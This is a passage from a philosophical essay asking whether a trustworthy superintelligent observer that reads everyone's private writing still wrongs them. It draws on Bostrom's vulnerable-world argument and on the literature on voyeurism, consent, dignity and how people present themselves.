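Mayes adds that punishments could become milder. If a fine deters in proportion to its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, a guaranteed $100 fine deters as much as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine. People don't always weigh risks this way, but a society that caught nearly every thief could probably punish each of them less.

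The trustworthy observer seems to meet the condition these arguments depend on, since it never abuses what it knows, but it also tells no one. If it reported a burglar, it would break its discretion and also misuse what it had learned, because the burglar is unlikely to see his arrest as good for him. To get the benefits Armstrong describes, we would have to make an exception for crime.

Even if the observer clears innocent people only when they ask, it can cast suspicion on those who don't. Suppose the police have 20 suspects for a burglary, all equally likely to have done it, and exactly one is guilty. Each may ask the observer to confirm that they were somewhere else, without revealing where. Seventeen innocent suspects do so. The burglar doesn't ask, and neither do two innocent women, one because she was with a lover and fears questions, the other because she objects to such certificates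 on principle. The observer has said nothing about these three people, but the chance that any one of them is guilty has risen from 5% to 33%. The seventeen benefit, but the two women come under more suspicion when they only wanted to keep an evening private.

With an explicit exception, the observer could name the burglar and spare both women, but the exception would have to specify which crimes it covers. In *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, Schneier points out that gay relationships and cannabis use were illegal in places where they later became accepted, and that acceptance depended on people first being able to break the law in private. An observer that reported every offence could have prevented that change. A benevolent one might report only offences that did serious harm, but it would then be deciding which laws to enforce, and people would have to trust its judgment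 about the law as well as trusting it to keep secrets.

The argument from crime can still hold despite these difficulties. Most people would probably accept an observer that reported murders because preventing murder is worth a great deal, but privacy could still be worth something too.

### Preventing catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) makes a similar argument with far more at stake. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, he imagines a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

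His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

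Bostrom first considers alternatives to surveillance. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Threats don't deter someone who is willing to die. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone, because even a few exceptions could destroy cities. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, a world of 8 billion has about 8,000 such people, and a police force that stopped 99% of them would still leave 80. So he concludes that a general defence against such a technology would require states to watch everyone closely enough to catch the preparations, and strong global governance to deal with states that refused.

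He illustrates how this might work with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the feed and may speak to the wearer or send a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and people monitor the officers for abuse.

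Bostrom doesn't recommend the tags. He calls his argument a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of something but may be outweighed, and he admits that such a system could protect despots and make people blandly conventional. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* had attacked the system as Bostrom's plan and a one-size-fits-all antidote, but its author conceded to a commenter that this language was sloppy. Other critics doubt that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Even if only one person in a billion did, that would be about eight people, which could be enough if each could release a deadly virus.

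A trustworthy superintelligence would make Bostrom's argument much stronger in one respect. It could replace the freedom officers, and nobody could use it to impose tyranny, the danger that worries him most about building such a system before an emergency. It would need permission to intervene against the plotter, but because his argument concerns acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, this permission would be narrower than permission to intervene against crime in general.

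In another respect, a superintelligence might weaken the argument. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for people instead of letting them buy their own synthesis machines. He thinks such measures would protect against only some black balls. A superintelligence might invent many more protective measures, such as vaccines that could be ready within days, and so greatly reduce the need for the tags. It probably wouldn't eliminate the need for observation, since some attacks may be impossible to defend against once they have begun.

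The argument also gives the observer no reason to take an interest in the diarist's quarrel with her sister. The observer might have to read the letter to check it for a plot, but having to do so would be a drawback of the search.

### Fewer human watchers

A superintelligent observer might even give people more privacy from one another. One optimistic account of privacy's history distinguishes between *social* privacy, which is privacy from one's own community, and *institutional* privacy, which is privacy from governments and companies. On this account, technology has mostly increased social privacy and reduced institutional privacy. Before industrialization, many families slept in a single room, and someone with an embarrassing question had to ask a neighbour, but a king of France in 1400 would have struggled even to count his subjects. A teenager today can look up contraception without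 anyone she knows finding out, although a company may keep a record of the search.

The account suggests that most people have gained overall. Hardly anyone would agree to show their extended family a live video of their bedroom in return for having every company delete their data. There are terrible exceptions, including the Uyghurs, whom the Chinese government has used surveillance to persecute. A trustworthy observer would not persecute anyone, so it would remove the main reason to fear giving up institutional privacy in exchange for social privacy.

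An old man who can no longer manage alone may depend on a nurse who washes him, a cleaner who sees the unpaid bills on his table, and a daughter who reads him his letters because his sight has failed. If machines run by the observer did all three jobs, no person would need to know about his body, his debts or his correspondence. He might miss the company, and his daughter might miss the letters, but he would have more privacy from other people than he has had for years. The observer already reads everything, so it would learn little new.

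He gains this because people no longer watch him. The gain doesn't depend on the observer watching everybody, since the machine that washes him doesn't need to know what his letters say, and he would be just as well off if the observer had never read the diary of the woman next door. The case shows that being known by a machine can be better than being known by a nurse, but it can't show that being known by the machine has no downside.

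People's choices today give the misuse argument some support. Someone who types a question into a search engine to avoid asking a friend seems less bothered by the company knowing than by her friend knowing. But she may assume that nobody at the company will look. One reader of the optimistic account also objected that her choice depends on what everyone else does. If all her friends look up their questions privately, she will be the only one who reveals her ignorance by asking aloud. She might then use the search engine to avoid standing out, even if she disliked being known by it.

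### What a benefit can prove

Taylor, Armstrong and Bostrom give reasons to think that people could gain a great deal from the observer's watching. The misuse argument is instead that people lose nothing by being known to the observer. Benefits such as solved murders or prevented plagues could not establish that, however large they were.

To test that claim, we have to keep the benefit the same and change only the watching. Suppose a vaccine would protect everyone from engineered viruses exactly as well as the observer could by watching them, at the same price and with no side effects. Suppose also that the observer is equally trustworthy whether or not it watches, and that watching would bring no other advantage. If being known to the observer did people no harm, they would have no reason to prefer the vaccine, but many probably would prefer it. A defender of the misuse argument can reply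 that these people have spent their lives among untrustworthy watchers and are applying an old habit where it no longer serves a purpose. That may be true, but showing it requires an argument about what being watched does to a person, not just about the benefits of surveillance.

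## Whether harmless observation can still violate dignity

Watching people may wrong them even if it changes nothing in their lives. Philosophers usually test this idea on the perfect voyeur, whose harmless watching nobody else ever learns about. Most people feel sure that he does something wrong, but Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and Perfect Voyeurism*, argues that the voyeur does not. Doyle concludes that attempts by the philosophers Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor to show that the watching is wrong all fail. He still wants courts to punish real voyeurism severely, to the extent that it can do grave harm once someone detects or publicizes it.

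If Doyle is right, the trustworthy observer seems to do nothing wrong, since it watches for the diarist's benefit while the voyeur watches for his own. If he is mistaken, we need to know what makes the voyeur's watching wrong, because the observer's watching may not share that feature.

Doyle grants that the intuition against the voyeur is stubborn. Utilitarians can explain it with a kind of argument that the philosopher R. M. Hare made familiar. People reason badly when tempted, so parents teach them simple rules, and anyone who has learned a rule well feels guilty about breaking it even on the rare occasion when that does no harm. Most peepers risk being discovered, so a rule against peeping is worth teaching. But parents would have just as much reason to teach it if peeping wronged people who never found out. An explanation like Hare's therefore shows only how the intuition could be mistaken.

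### Harm that nobody feels

Boonin (2017), in *What's Wrong With Voyeurism?*, asks whether a peeping Tom harms his victims if nobody discovers him. His example is Gerald Foos, a motel owner near Denver who reportedly watched his guests' intimate lives in secret for several decades. According to the journalist Gay Talese, Foos insisted that this was harmless because the guests didn't know about it.

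A victim's ignorance doesn't make an act harmless. If a thief takes $100 from a man who never checks his bank balance, the man is still $100 poorer. Foos's guests lost no money or property, so their case is closer to one in Thomas Nagel's 1970 essay *Death*, in which a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. Nagel thought this was a misfortune for the man even if he never suffered from it. Many people agree, because if they found out that their own friends treated them this way, they would hate the betrayal itself and not only the discovery.

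Someone who thinks that only experiences make a life better or worse will deny that Foos harmed his guests. On a rival view, a life goes worse when things the person wants do not happen. Derek Parfit pointed out that this view needs a limit. If a woman meets a sick stranger and hopes he will recover, his recovery years later, when she has forgotten him, does not improve her life. So perhaps only a person's wishes about their own life should count. The diarist's wish that nobody read her diary is clearly about her own life, so it would count.

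On this view, if she wants the diary to stay unread for its own sake, and not because of what a reader might do, the observer harms her by reading it, even in secret. An observer that serves her good by her own standards would have to count the reading itself as a harm, unless she would give up that wish if she reflected on it.

### Risk, motive and deception

Other explanations of what the voyeur does wrong don't depend on harm. In a 1997 article about computers and privacy, Moor imagined a man called Tom who secretly searches someone's records and films them at home, but never hurts them, steals from them or tells anyone. Moor thought that Tom still violates his victim's security. That seems right only if security includes freedom from risk. A voyeur puts his victim at risk because he can't be sure his secret will stay safe, just as a drunk driver endangers people even if he gets home without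 hitting anyone. Foos's secret came out because he told Talese, who wrote a book about him. This objection doesn't apply to the trustworthy observer, because the thought experiment rules out leaks and changes of heart.

A voyeur may also be acting unfairly. He relies on the convention that people don't look through one another's windows, because without it his victims would be more careful, and he presumably expects others to respect it when he is in his own home. Draeger (2011), in *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong*, lists broken conventions, deceit and harmful consequences among voyeurism's troubling features, and judges it something of a moral misdemeanour. The superintelligent observer doesn't exploit anyone's restraint in this way. It could read the woman's diary however carefully she hid it, and it doesn't claim a privacy that it denies her.

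The voyeur's motive is another obvious difference. In *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, Lundgren (2021) imagines that a gust of wind blows a woman's clothes away in the street. A passer-by who happens to see her has done nothing wrong, but Lundgren argues that he violates her right to privacy if he keeps staring when she obviously doesn't want him to. Lundgren allows that he may keep looking if she needs help and he can't give it otherwise.

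The trustworthy observer resembles the helper more than the starer, so the diarist can't complain that it is using her for its own enjoyment. But a kind motive doesn't make all watching acceptable. Suppose the passer-by helped the woman, followed her home, and then watched her through her window for forty years in case she needed help again. Even if she believed that was his reason, she could still want him to stop.

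In his 1971 essay *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons*, Benn objects to covert watching because it deceives the person being watched. He thought that respecting someone as a person means treating her as a chooser, who acts on her own understanding of her situation. The diarist misunderstands hers, because she thinks nobody else is reading what she writes. Benn held that a spy deliberately creates this kind of false belief and so frustrates, for reasons that cannot be her own, her attempt to choose rationally.

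Ignorance of this kind is common, and usually nobody is to blame for it. A woman singing in her kitchen may not know that her neighbour can hear her through the wall. Benn could answer that the spy keeps his victim ignorant on purpose, but so do friends planning a surprise party for the woman. Benn's last condition separates the friends from the spy, because she would share the purpose of the party.

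That condition makes Benn's argument weaker against a trustworthy observer than against a spy. If the observer reads covertly in order to help the woman on her own terms, its reasons may well be hers too, unless she would rather go without the help than be observed. So covert reading deceives her in the way Benn objects to only if she would have objected to it, and an observer that knew her well enough would know whether she would.

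The observer could remove the deception by announcing that it reads everything. Most adults would then know who was reading, though infants and some people with dementia couldn't understand any such announcement. Benn didn't think that openness was enough. He held that anyone who doesn't want others to scrutinize her has a reasonable claim that they should not, although other considerations can defeat it. A diarist who is told that she has a reader still hasn't been asked whether she wants one.

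### Consent

Consent changes what someone else may do. An invitation turns a trespasser into a guest, and consent to being observed might turn the observer into something like a confidant. But it is unclear how anyone could give that consent.

Lundgren argues that people who go out in public implicitly consent to being seen, though not to being stared at. This makes sense because they could have stayed at home or covered whatever they wanted to keep from view. An observer that sees into every home removes that choice, so it could not infer consent from where people go and would have to ask them outright.

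Suppose the superintelligence asks to read the diarist's diary, and she says yes and means it, though she knows it will read the diary whatever she answers. John Locke described a similar case in the seventeenth century. A sleeping man is carried into a room with someone he longs to talk to and locked in. He wakes up and is glad to stay. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily even though he couldn't leave. In the same way, the diarist can welcome a reader she couldn't have turned away, and the reading then doesn't go against her wishes.

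However, a person can be willing without having a say. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that he will operate whatever she answers, and she agrees because she wants the operation. Perhaps he doesn't wrong her by operating, but he has treated her answer as if it had no authority. Her agreement can't justify his policy, because he would have operated even if she had refused. An observer that reads everyone whether or not they agree is in the same position. If 99% of people welcomed it, they would have little to complain about, but their agreement would not justify reading the other 1%.

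Consent justifies the reading only if the observer would obey a refusal and wouldn't make people needlessly worse off for refusing. A doctor who can't diagnose a rash without seeing it isn't coercing a patient who would rather keep his shirt on. But the doctor would be pressuring him if she also refused to set his broken wrist until he took the shirt off. A benevolent observer would still give people who refuse all the help that doesn't depend on reading about their lives.

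Even then, one person's consent often exposes someone else. Suppose the diarist refuses and her sister accepts. The sister remembers the old quarrel, has letters from the diarist, and sees her at family dinners. Most people think the sister may tell a discreet friend what she remembers, so perhaps she may tell the observer too. But the friend hears only the sister's side, while the observer could combine her memories with those of colleagues, shopkeepers and former boyfriends and infer much of what is in the diary without opening it. To respect the diarist's refusal, the observer would have to refrain from making those inferences as well as from reading the diary.

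If the observer were allowed to observe only occasions when everyone present had accepted being observed, it would miss a great deal. Suppose 90% of people accept, and each decides independently. Both people will have accepted in 81% of two-person conversations, but all six will have accepted at only 53% of six-person dinners.

A society might instead vote on whether to allow the observer. Laws bind people who voted against them, and a majority may sometimes be entitled to tax everyone, so perhaps it could also impose an observer. But the diarist who voted no has not consented, so something other than her consent must justify the observer reading her diary.

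### Whether there is a right to privacy at all

Consent matters here only if the diarist has a claim against being observed without her permission. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu deny that we have a moral right to privacy, meaning a right that other people not acquire certain true beliefs about us. They accept that there can be good reasons for a legal right. They think that acquiring a belief happens to us, much as fear does, and isn't something we do. Someone who looks at an open page can't decide not to understand it. But rights, they argue, can only require people to act or not to act. So other people can violate our rights by how they get information, such as by breaking into a house, or by what they do with it, such as by blackmailing us, but not simply by coming to know it.

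This argument is close to the misuse argument, and its proponents explain the fear of being followed in a similar way. They say that hardly anyone would follow a person for long without planning to use what they learned, and that this plan makes people uneasy. Lundgren replies that staring can make people feel like objects even if they don't suspect any plan. That is a good reply when people know they are being watched, but it can't explain what is wrong with covert watching, since nobody feels like an object because of a stare they never notice.

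A better objection to the claim that knowing is not an act is that the observer can control the acts that lead to knowing. A driver can't decide not to fall asleep, but he can stop driving when he is tired, and other road users may reasonably demand that he does. Likewise, the observer can't decide not to understand a page it has read, but it can leave the diary shut. Persson and Savulescu accept that looking is an act and can be wrong, but they think it is wrong only because of its means or consequences, never because of the knowledge it produces.

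Suppose a man points a telescope at the diarist's window and reads over her shoulder. He touches neither her body nor her property, and he does no harm afterwards. If his looking is wrong, it is hard to say why without mentioning what he learns. Persson and Savulescu could insist that it isn't wrong. They similarly say that imaginary beings who had X-ray vision, or could read a mind by glancing into someone's eyes, would not violate anyone's rights over their body or home, because their glances would affect people no more than ordinary glances do. But readers who are sure the man with the telescope wrongs the diarist will take this as a reason to reject their theory.

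#### An all-knowing God

Persson and Savulescu have another argument, which they consider almost conclusive. Many people believe both in a right to privacy and in a morally perfect, all-knowing God. If that right existed, such a God would violate it constantly and so could not be morally perfect. Yet believers never accuse God of this. Persson and Savulescu explain that God would learn things by the best means and use them for the best ends, so he would respect every requirement that people confuse with a right to privacy.

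The trustworthy observer resembles an all-knowing God, and Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, gives several reasons to doubt that such a God would disprove a right to privacy. An imaginary God can't disprove a right, since for any right we can imagine a being that would conflict with it. If God does exist, or could exist, the right might hold only between human beings, just as people may think that a dog can't affect their privacy. Or God's knowledge might reduce people's privacy without violating their right to it, because he can't help knowing everything. If he can help it, he would presumably refrain unless something overrode the right. Lundgren concludes that the argument shows at most that other considerations can override the right, which hardly anyone disputes.

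These replies are much weaker as excuses for a superintelligence. Its knowledge of the diary is avoidable, since somebody has to build it, connect it to cameras and let it read. And even if the right to privacy holds only between human beings, it still applies to the people who build and connect the system. They might wrong the diarist by arranging for something to read her diary, even if they never learn a word of it, much as a man who releases a dog into her garden is responsible for the flower beds it digs up.

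Believers could also respond to the conflict by keeping the right to privacy. Lackey (1984), in *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy*, derives that right from a right to moral autonomy that people hold even against a divine being. He concludes that if God exists and persists in knowing everything, he violates a human right without justification. Lackey agrees with Persson and Savulescu that the right is incompatible with an all-knowing, perfect God, but disagrees with them about which to give up. So the God argument will persuade only people who are more confident that an all-knowing being could be blameless than that they have the right. Someone who is unsure whether a superintelligent reader would wrong her is likely to be just as unsure about God.

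Elliott and Soifer (2017), in *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state*, hold that God has both an excuse and a justification for infringing people's privacy, and that the same defence can support a theory of when a state may do so. An excuse means that an agent isn't to blame for an infringement, while a justification means that the infringement was the right thing to do. If God is excused because he can't avoid knowing, that excuse doesn't apply to a government, which can switch off its cameras. A government might share a justification, such as protecting people, but it would have to show that watching them was necessary and that it could be trusted with what it saw. A superintelligence would be more trustworthy than any government, but it could switch off its cameras too, so it would need a justification and would have to stop watching wherever it could protect people equally well without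 doing so.

### Being treated as someone whose life is her own

The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein thought that privacy protects dignity itself. William Prosser had divided the American law of privacy into four separate wrongs that protected different interests, such as reputation and peace of mind. In a 1964 article replying to Prosser, Bloustein argued that in all the privacy cases the defendant had demeaned someone's individuality.

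In one of those cases, a Michigan doctor brought a young man along to help carry his things to a house where a woman was giving birth. The woman and her husband assumed that the young man had medical training. When she later found out that he had none, she sued, and in 1881 the state's highest court upheld her award. In Bloustein's view, the two men had wronged her by intruding on the birth, whether or not she was upset.

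The young man meant no harm, but the case combines several possible wrongs, since the doctor let the woman believe something false and she never agreed to have a layman in the room. To isolate dignity, suppose the doctor had told her the truth, and she had put up with the young man because there was no other doctor for miles. Many people would feel that she had still suffered an indignity, although a smaller one. But they might be reacting to her lack of choice. The indignity would disappear if she had cheerfully invited him in, which suggests that dignity depends partly on consent. People are offended when someone treats her body, or her diary, as open to others without her say.

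In *Wrongful Observation*, Frowe and Parry (2019) give a more exact account of how an act can insult someone's status. They call a wrong degrading if it expresses that the victim lacks equal moral status, for example that she doesn't have full rights over her own body. Slavery and bullying normally do this, but breaking a promise normally doesn't. They argue that watching alone can degrade a person, as when a man visits a website to look at intimate photographs that a woman's former partner posted without her consent. Their claim covers only watching degrading wrongs and what those wrongs produce, and they don't base it on privacy.

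An observer that reads everybody's diary doesn't rank any diarist below her neighbours. In that respect it is less insulting than most human surveillance, which tends to single out prisoners, the poor or an unpopular minority. Watching everybody could still imply that all humans rank below the observer, but that objection is as much about unequal power as about being watched.

An observer that treats everyone equally can still treat everyone badly. People watch babies and patients at risk of suicide almost constantly, out of concern. Adults accept this because they think that a baby can't yet run her own life and that the patient temporarily can't. If the observer watched every competent adult in the same way, the adults might reasonably ask whether it thought the same of them. It could answer that it didn't doubt their competence and was only gathering what it needed to help, as an accountant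 does with a client's receipts. But the client gives the accountant those receipts, while the observer would take information that nobody had given it.

Jeffrey Reiman's 1976 article *Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood* explains why the handing over might matter so much. Reiman called privacy a social ritual that gives each individual "moral title to his existence", a definition Kahn cites in *Privacy as a Legal Principle of Identity Maintenance*. By leaving people alone in certain ways, others acknowledge that people's bodies, thoughts and actions are their own. When the diarist's sister knocks before coming in, or puts the diary back unopened, she treats the diarist as the owner of her own life. Reiman thought children need this treatment to become persons in the full sense, and adults need it to go on seeing themselves as persons.

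Defenders of the observer can reply that rituals depend on convention. People show respect by taking off their shoes in some cultures and their hats in others, and a society that had lived with a benevolent observer for generations might find other ways to show that each person's life was her own. People could also keep the existing ritual among themselves, so the sister would still knock and nobody else would open the diary. If privacy matters because of how people acknowledge one another, an observer outside the ritual might not disturb it.

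Many religious people have believed that God knew their every thought, and they still respected one another's privacy and thought of themselves as persons. Their experience seems to show that complete observation need not violate dignity, but it may not carry over to a machine. Many of them also believed that their lives ultimately belonged to God, which gave them a reason to accept God's knowledge of their thoughts that they would not have had for any other observer. Someone whose diary a machine reads may not believe that her life belongs to the machine, and a machine that meant only to help her would not want her to believe it.

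Reiman thought it enough for people to control who sees them in some significant places, as long as they could really go there when they wanted to. On that view, the observer could read most of what the diarist writes without denying that her life is her own, as long as she could keep a notebook closed to it. If she then chose to leave the notebook open, she would be confiding in the observer as people confide in a friend, and by reading it the observer would acknowledge her title to her life.

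## How privacy lets people shape who they are

A notebook closed to the observer is worth having only if the diarist can do something with it that she couldn't do with an open one. Reiman thought privacy helps a person see her life as her own. Other philosophers connect it with everyday activities, such as making friends or trying out an opinion before defending it. They mostly had human onlookers in mind, but the observer doesn't tell other people what it sees. So for each account, we need to ask whom the diarist needs privacy from.

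### Telling different people different things

A chess player may analyse an adjourned game in private because his opponent could use the results. In his 1975 essay *Why Privacy Is Important*, James Rachels wanted to explain why people also value privacy about ordinary things that nobody could use against them. He argued that people want several kinds of relationship, and that these differ partly in what people tell each other. Santa Clara University's *Why We Care About Privacy* gives examples of things people tell a friend but not a casual acquaintance, or discuss with a spouse but not an employer. If everyone learned the same things about someone, that person's relationships would become more alike.

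Rachels didn't think this made people hypocrites. A man who is joyful at home and businesslike at work need not be faking in either place. Malloggi (2017) objects that Rachels may give social norms too much weight, because he ties each relationship to a fairly definite pattern of behaviour, while there is more to a person's identity than her roles.

The observer changes almost none of this. The diarist can still keep her religious doubts from the headteacher, discuss them with her husband, and complain about both men to a friend. Only her relationship with the observer is beyond her power to adjust. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Ali Khan and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who can read minds. Patients expect to choose what they tell a doctor, and this doctor would learn things they had not chosen to tell. Register and colleagues count that as a loss of privacy, but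 they think whether it is bad overall depends on how it affects patients' health and other ends. The diarist may not care much if she never deals with the observer. But if it is also her doctor and adviser, she deals every day with something she can't keep at a distance by withholding information.

Charles Fried, who much later defended computer screening of phone calls, argued in 1968 that privacy makes intimacy possible. He thought intimacy consists partly in sharing personal information that people don't share with everyone and have a right to keep to themselves. He compared privacy to capital that people spend on friendship and love. Philosophical Eggs' *God and Privacy* quotes a summary of his view, according to which love, friendship and trust are possible only if people have privacy and grant it to one another.

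People can still become closer by confiding in each other when an observer already knows what they share. A woman who tells her husband that she is pregnant gives him no less because the laboratory that tested her blood knew first, since he is still the person she chose to tell. Reiman also objected to Fried and Rachels that patients often tell a psychoanalyst more than they tell a lover, without being more intimate with the analyst. He thought that sharing is intimate because the two people care about each other. If he is right, intimacy between people depends even less on what the observer knows.

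### Controlling how one appears

David Velleman's 2001 essay *The Genesis of Shame* explains why people need to choose what they show. Someone who acted on every impulse would be impossible to talk to or work with, because nobody could make sense of him. People therefore hold some impulses back, which lets others see that they can be talked to and worked with. Holding back need not be deceitful, since a woman who doesn't scratch during a meeting isn't claiming that she never itches.

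Velleman thought that shame is anxiety about losing control over how we appear to others. On his reading, Adam and Eve covered themselves because their bodies could reveal desires they had not chosen to reveal. Berkovski, in *Two Notions of Shame*, traces the idea to St Augustine and argues that it is not a credible alternative to the usual view that shame is mainly an injury to self-esteem. But people could need control over how they appear even if Velleman was wrong about shame.

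Andrei Marmor, in his 2015 article *What Is the Right to Privacy?*, bases the right on people's interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. Someone violates the right by changing a person's surroundings in a way that greatly reduces her control without adequate justification, for instance by hiding a camera in a changing room. The right covers only a reasonable measure of control because nobody has complete control. In one of Elliott and Soifer's examples, a disapproving teetotal acquaintance happens to see someone going into a liquor store.

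The diarist can still control how she appears to other people, but not how she appears to the observer. Whoever built the observer has changed her surroundings in roughly the way Marmor describes. Velleman's account suggests a reason not to mind this. She needs to make herself intelligible to other people so that they can cooperate with her, but the observer understands her without her help.

A person observed by a superintelligence may be bothered that it doesn't need her to explain herself. A friend has to rely partly on what she says. The superintelligence can listen politely, but it could have worked everything out without her, as a vet can diagnose a horse that can't describe its symptoms.

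### Building a persona

Elliott and Soifer describe how people can change by showing themselves to others. People normally know more about themselves than others do, which Elliott and Soifer call epistemic privilege. Exceptions include small children whose parents understand them better than they understand themselves. Epistemic privilege lets people influence how others see them by choosing what to reveal, and they usually build a different persona for each audience.

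A man who wants others to find him witty makes the remarks he thinks are funny and keeps the dull ones to himself. If nobody laughs, he may stop thinking of himself as witty, or he may decide that his friends are poor judges of wit. Elliott and Soifer call this process a feedback loop. They think people need it to understand themselves and to become autonomous, meaning able to direct their own lives.

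In their view, nobody can build a persona in front of people who already know everything. Suppose the diarist wants to seem forgiving, so she tells a new colleague about a quarrel she let go. Forgiving people in her position would tell this story 60% of the time, and unforgiving people 20% of the time. The colleague knows nothing about her and starts with a 50% estimate that she is forgiving, which the story should raise to 75%. The observer has read years of grudges in her diary and starts at 2%, which the same story should raise only to about 6%. If the observer already knew why she was telling the story, its estimate might not move at all.

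The observer could still react to her, and she could still learn from its reaction. She might even learn more from it than from her friends, who may be too polite to tell her that she bears grudges. But it would be judging the person she already is, and people often acquire a trait by being treated as if they already had it. For example, a nervous new teacher acts calmly in front of her class. Her pupils treat her as a calm person, partly because they don't know how frightened she is, and after a term or two she becomes one.

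A discreet observer wouldn't spoil this by telling the pupils, but it could by telling the teacher at the wrong moment that she is fooling only them. Even if it stays silent, she may know that it has an opinion. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to take the genetic test for the mutation. If a laboratory had already tested everyone and would give each person their own result on request, these people could still choose not to ask, but some would probably find it harder to stop thinking about the question. Register and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which being interpreted by others can push someone towards a view of herself that she would otherwise have avoided. This may make her more self-aware, or it may only make her ashamed.

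Julie Cohen's 2013 article *What Privacy Is For* emphasizes experimentation more than reputation. Cohen argues that people keep developing through culture and relationships, and that privacy gives them room to play and to change in ways nobody planned, rather than protecting a self that is already complete. She worries mainly about companies and governments that try to make people predictable. Elliott and Soifer mention this worry but doubt that it always concerns privacy. They would say that a man may have lost autonomy without losing privacy if his habits change only because a system has made some choices more convenient, and not because he wants to be seen in a particular way.

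The trustworthy observer has no commercial reason to keep the diarist predictable, and it could suggest books unlike any she has read. It will also remember every failed experiment, including the month she wrote bad poems under a new name. Being remembered this way by people is a burden because they hold the past against her or tease her about it. The observer would do neither, and it would give an old entry only the weight it deserved in judging what she is like now. But because the observer remembers the poems, she can start again only with people who have never heard of them.

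### Telling someone what they already know

The philosophers Margaret Falls-Corbitt and Michael McLain argued in 1992 that God would respect people's privacy by choosing not to know some things about them. They thought intimacy of the human kind requires people to disclose their own stories voluntarily, which nobody can do with a listener who already knows everything.

Davison (1997), in *Privacy and Control*, replies that people often disclose what the other person already knows. Parents who have found out about a child's misbehaviour may ask about it anyway, to give the child a chance to own up, and this can work even if the child knows they know. Adults, too, may admit or confess things the other person already knows. To anyone who insists that true disclosure has to convey new information, Davison asks why intimacy should need that kind of disclosure. He quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought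 that God always knows people completely, as he knows earthworms and cabbages, but that they can change how he knows them by assenting to being known, which Lewis called unveiling.

So the diarist could tell the observer about the angry letter to her sister, and this might bring her closer to the observer. But confessing what the observer already knows does not give her everything that revealing a secret would. A child who owns up has usually spent some time deciding whether to let the parents know, and the confession means something partly because they might not have found out otherwise. The diarist can decide only whether to talk about the letter.

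When the diarist reread her letter the next day, she disliked how she sounded and decided to go on being a patient sister. She went through something like Elliott and Soifer's loop, with herself as the audience. If the observer read the letter covertly, that changed neither this process nor her relationship with her sister, who still knows only the patient persona.

A diarist who knows about the observer writes even a first draft with a reader in mind. Falls-Corbitt and McLain worried that people who believed God heard all their thoughts would experience their private musings as "unwanted performances". They thought such people would struggle to regard their thoughts as entirely their own, or to explore repugnant ideas that might turn out to be true. Davison replies that a thought is still your own when someone else knows about it, and that he would feel more responsible for his thoughts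 if God were aware of them. He adds that people who believed in an all-knowing God have adopted ideas they were supposed to find unthinkable.

Davison also says that it doesn't matter if a listener makes such thinking harder, unless it becomes extremely difficult. That is a fair reply to the claim that independent thought *requires* privacy from God. But it doesn't help the misuse argument, according to which people lose nothing by being known to the observer. If the diarist finds it even slightly harder to write an honest draft, she has lost something. Experiments are needed to find out how much people censor themselves in front of a trusted reader.

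Trust raises a similar problem. Falls-Corbitt and McLain held that people who think God sees everything can't learn that he trusts them. Davison replies that trusting someone means not controlling what they do, and is compatible with knowing what they will do. He even says he could trust his five-year-old nephew not to eat some candy while knowing the boy would eat it. That seems strained, since most people would say he had only pretended to trust the boy. His point is more convincing when the person who trusts knows that the other will behave well. A woman who is certain that her oldest friend won't read her diary may leave it on the table because she trusts her friend.

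A person may also be able to keep up a persona in front of someone who knows better. Thomas Nagel, in his 1998 essay *Concealment and Exposure*, argued that people get along partly by not acknowledging many things that both sides know. Two colleagues may both know that one applied for the other's job, and work together happily as long as neither brings it up. The observer could likewise not mention the letter, and respond to the diarist as the patient sister she has decided to be.

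This would spare her some awkwardness, but it wouldn't satisfy the interest Elliott and Soifer describe, because people want others to think well of them, not just to behave as if they did. Perhaps the observer could honestly think well of her and treat her accordingly, because it knows both that she was furious and that she put the letter away. A reader who knew only about her fury would think less of her than one who knew the whole story.

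### Confiding in machines

Some people already tell machines things they don't tell anyone else. Register and colleagues list eight values that privacy promotes but take no position on rights, though one of them, Savulescu, denies elsewhere that there is a moral right to privacy. They cite a study of users of Replika, a companion chatbot, which found that users disclosed more when the chatbot seemed more human and authentic. In other studies, people who shared information with machines felt some rapport and felt less negative, much as they might have with a human companion. But some people find humanlike machines uncomfortable and tell them less, so Register and colleagues treat their predictions as provisional.

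In 2022, Elliott and Soifer doubted that dealing with AI could shape a person's identity much, since someone with a bad credit rating would still be the same person. That comparison suits a system that silently calculates a score and never explains it. A chatbot, however, replies to what people tell it, so they can adjust what they say next. Register and colleagues expect humanlike agents to affect autonomy and self-presentation more than earlier systems did.

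They also suggest that a machine therapist might offer "accessless" care. If the machine doesn't understand or experience what a patient says, and nobody else can obtain the record, the patient can speak without anyone judging him. A superintelligence that understood everything could not offer this. It could promise not to think badly of him, as a good human therapist does, but some patients may want to speak because nobody is there to hear them. They would need a simpler machine that the superintelligence didn't monitor.

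### Knowing someone well enough to steer them

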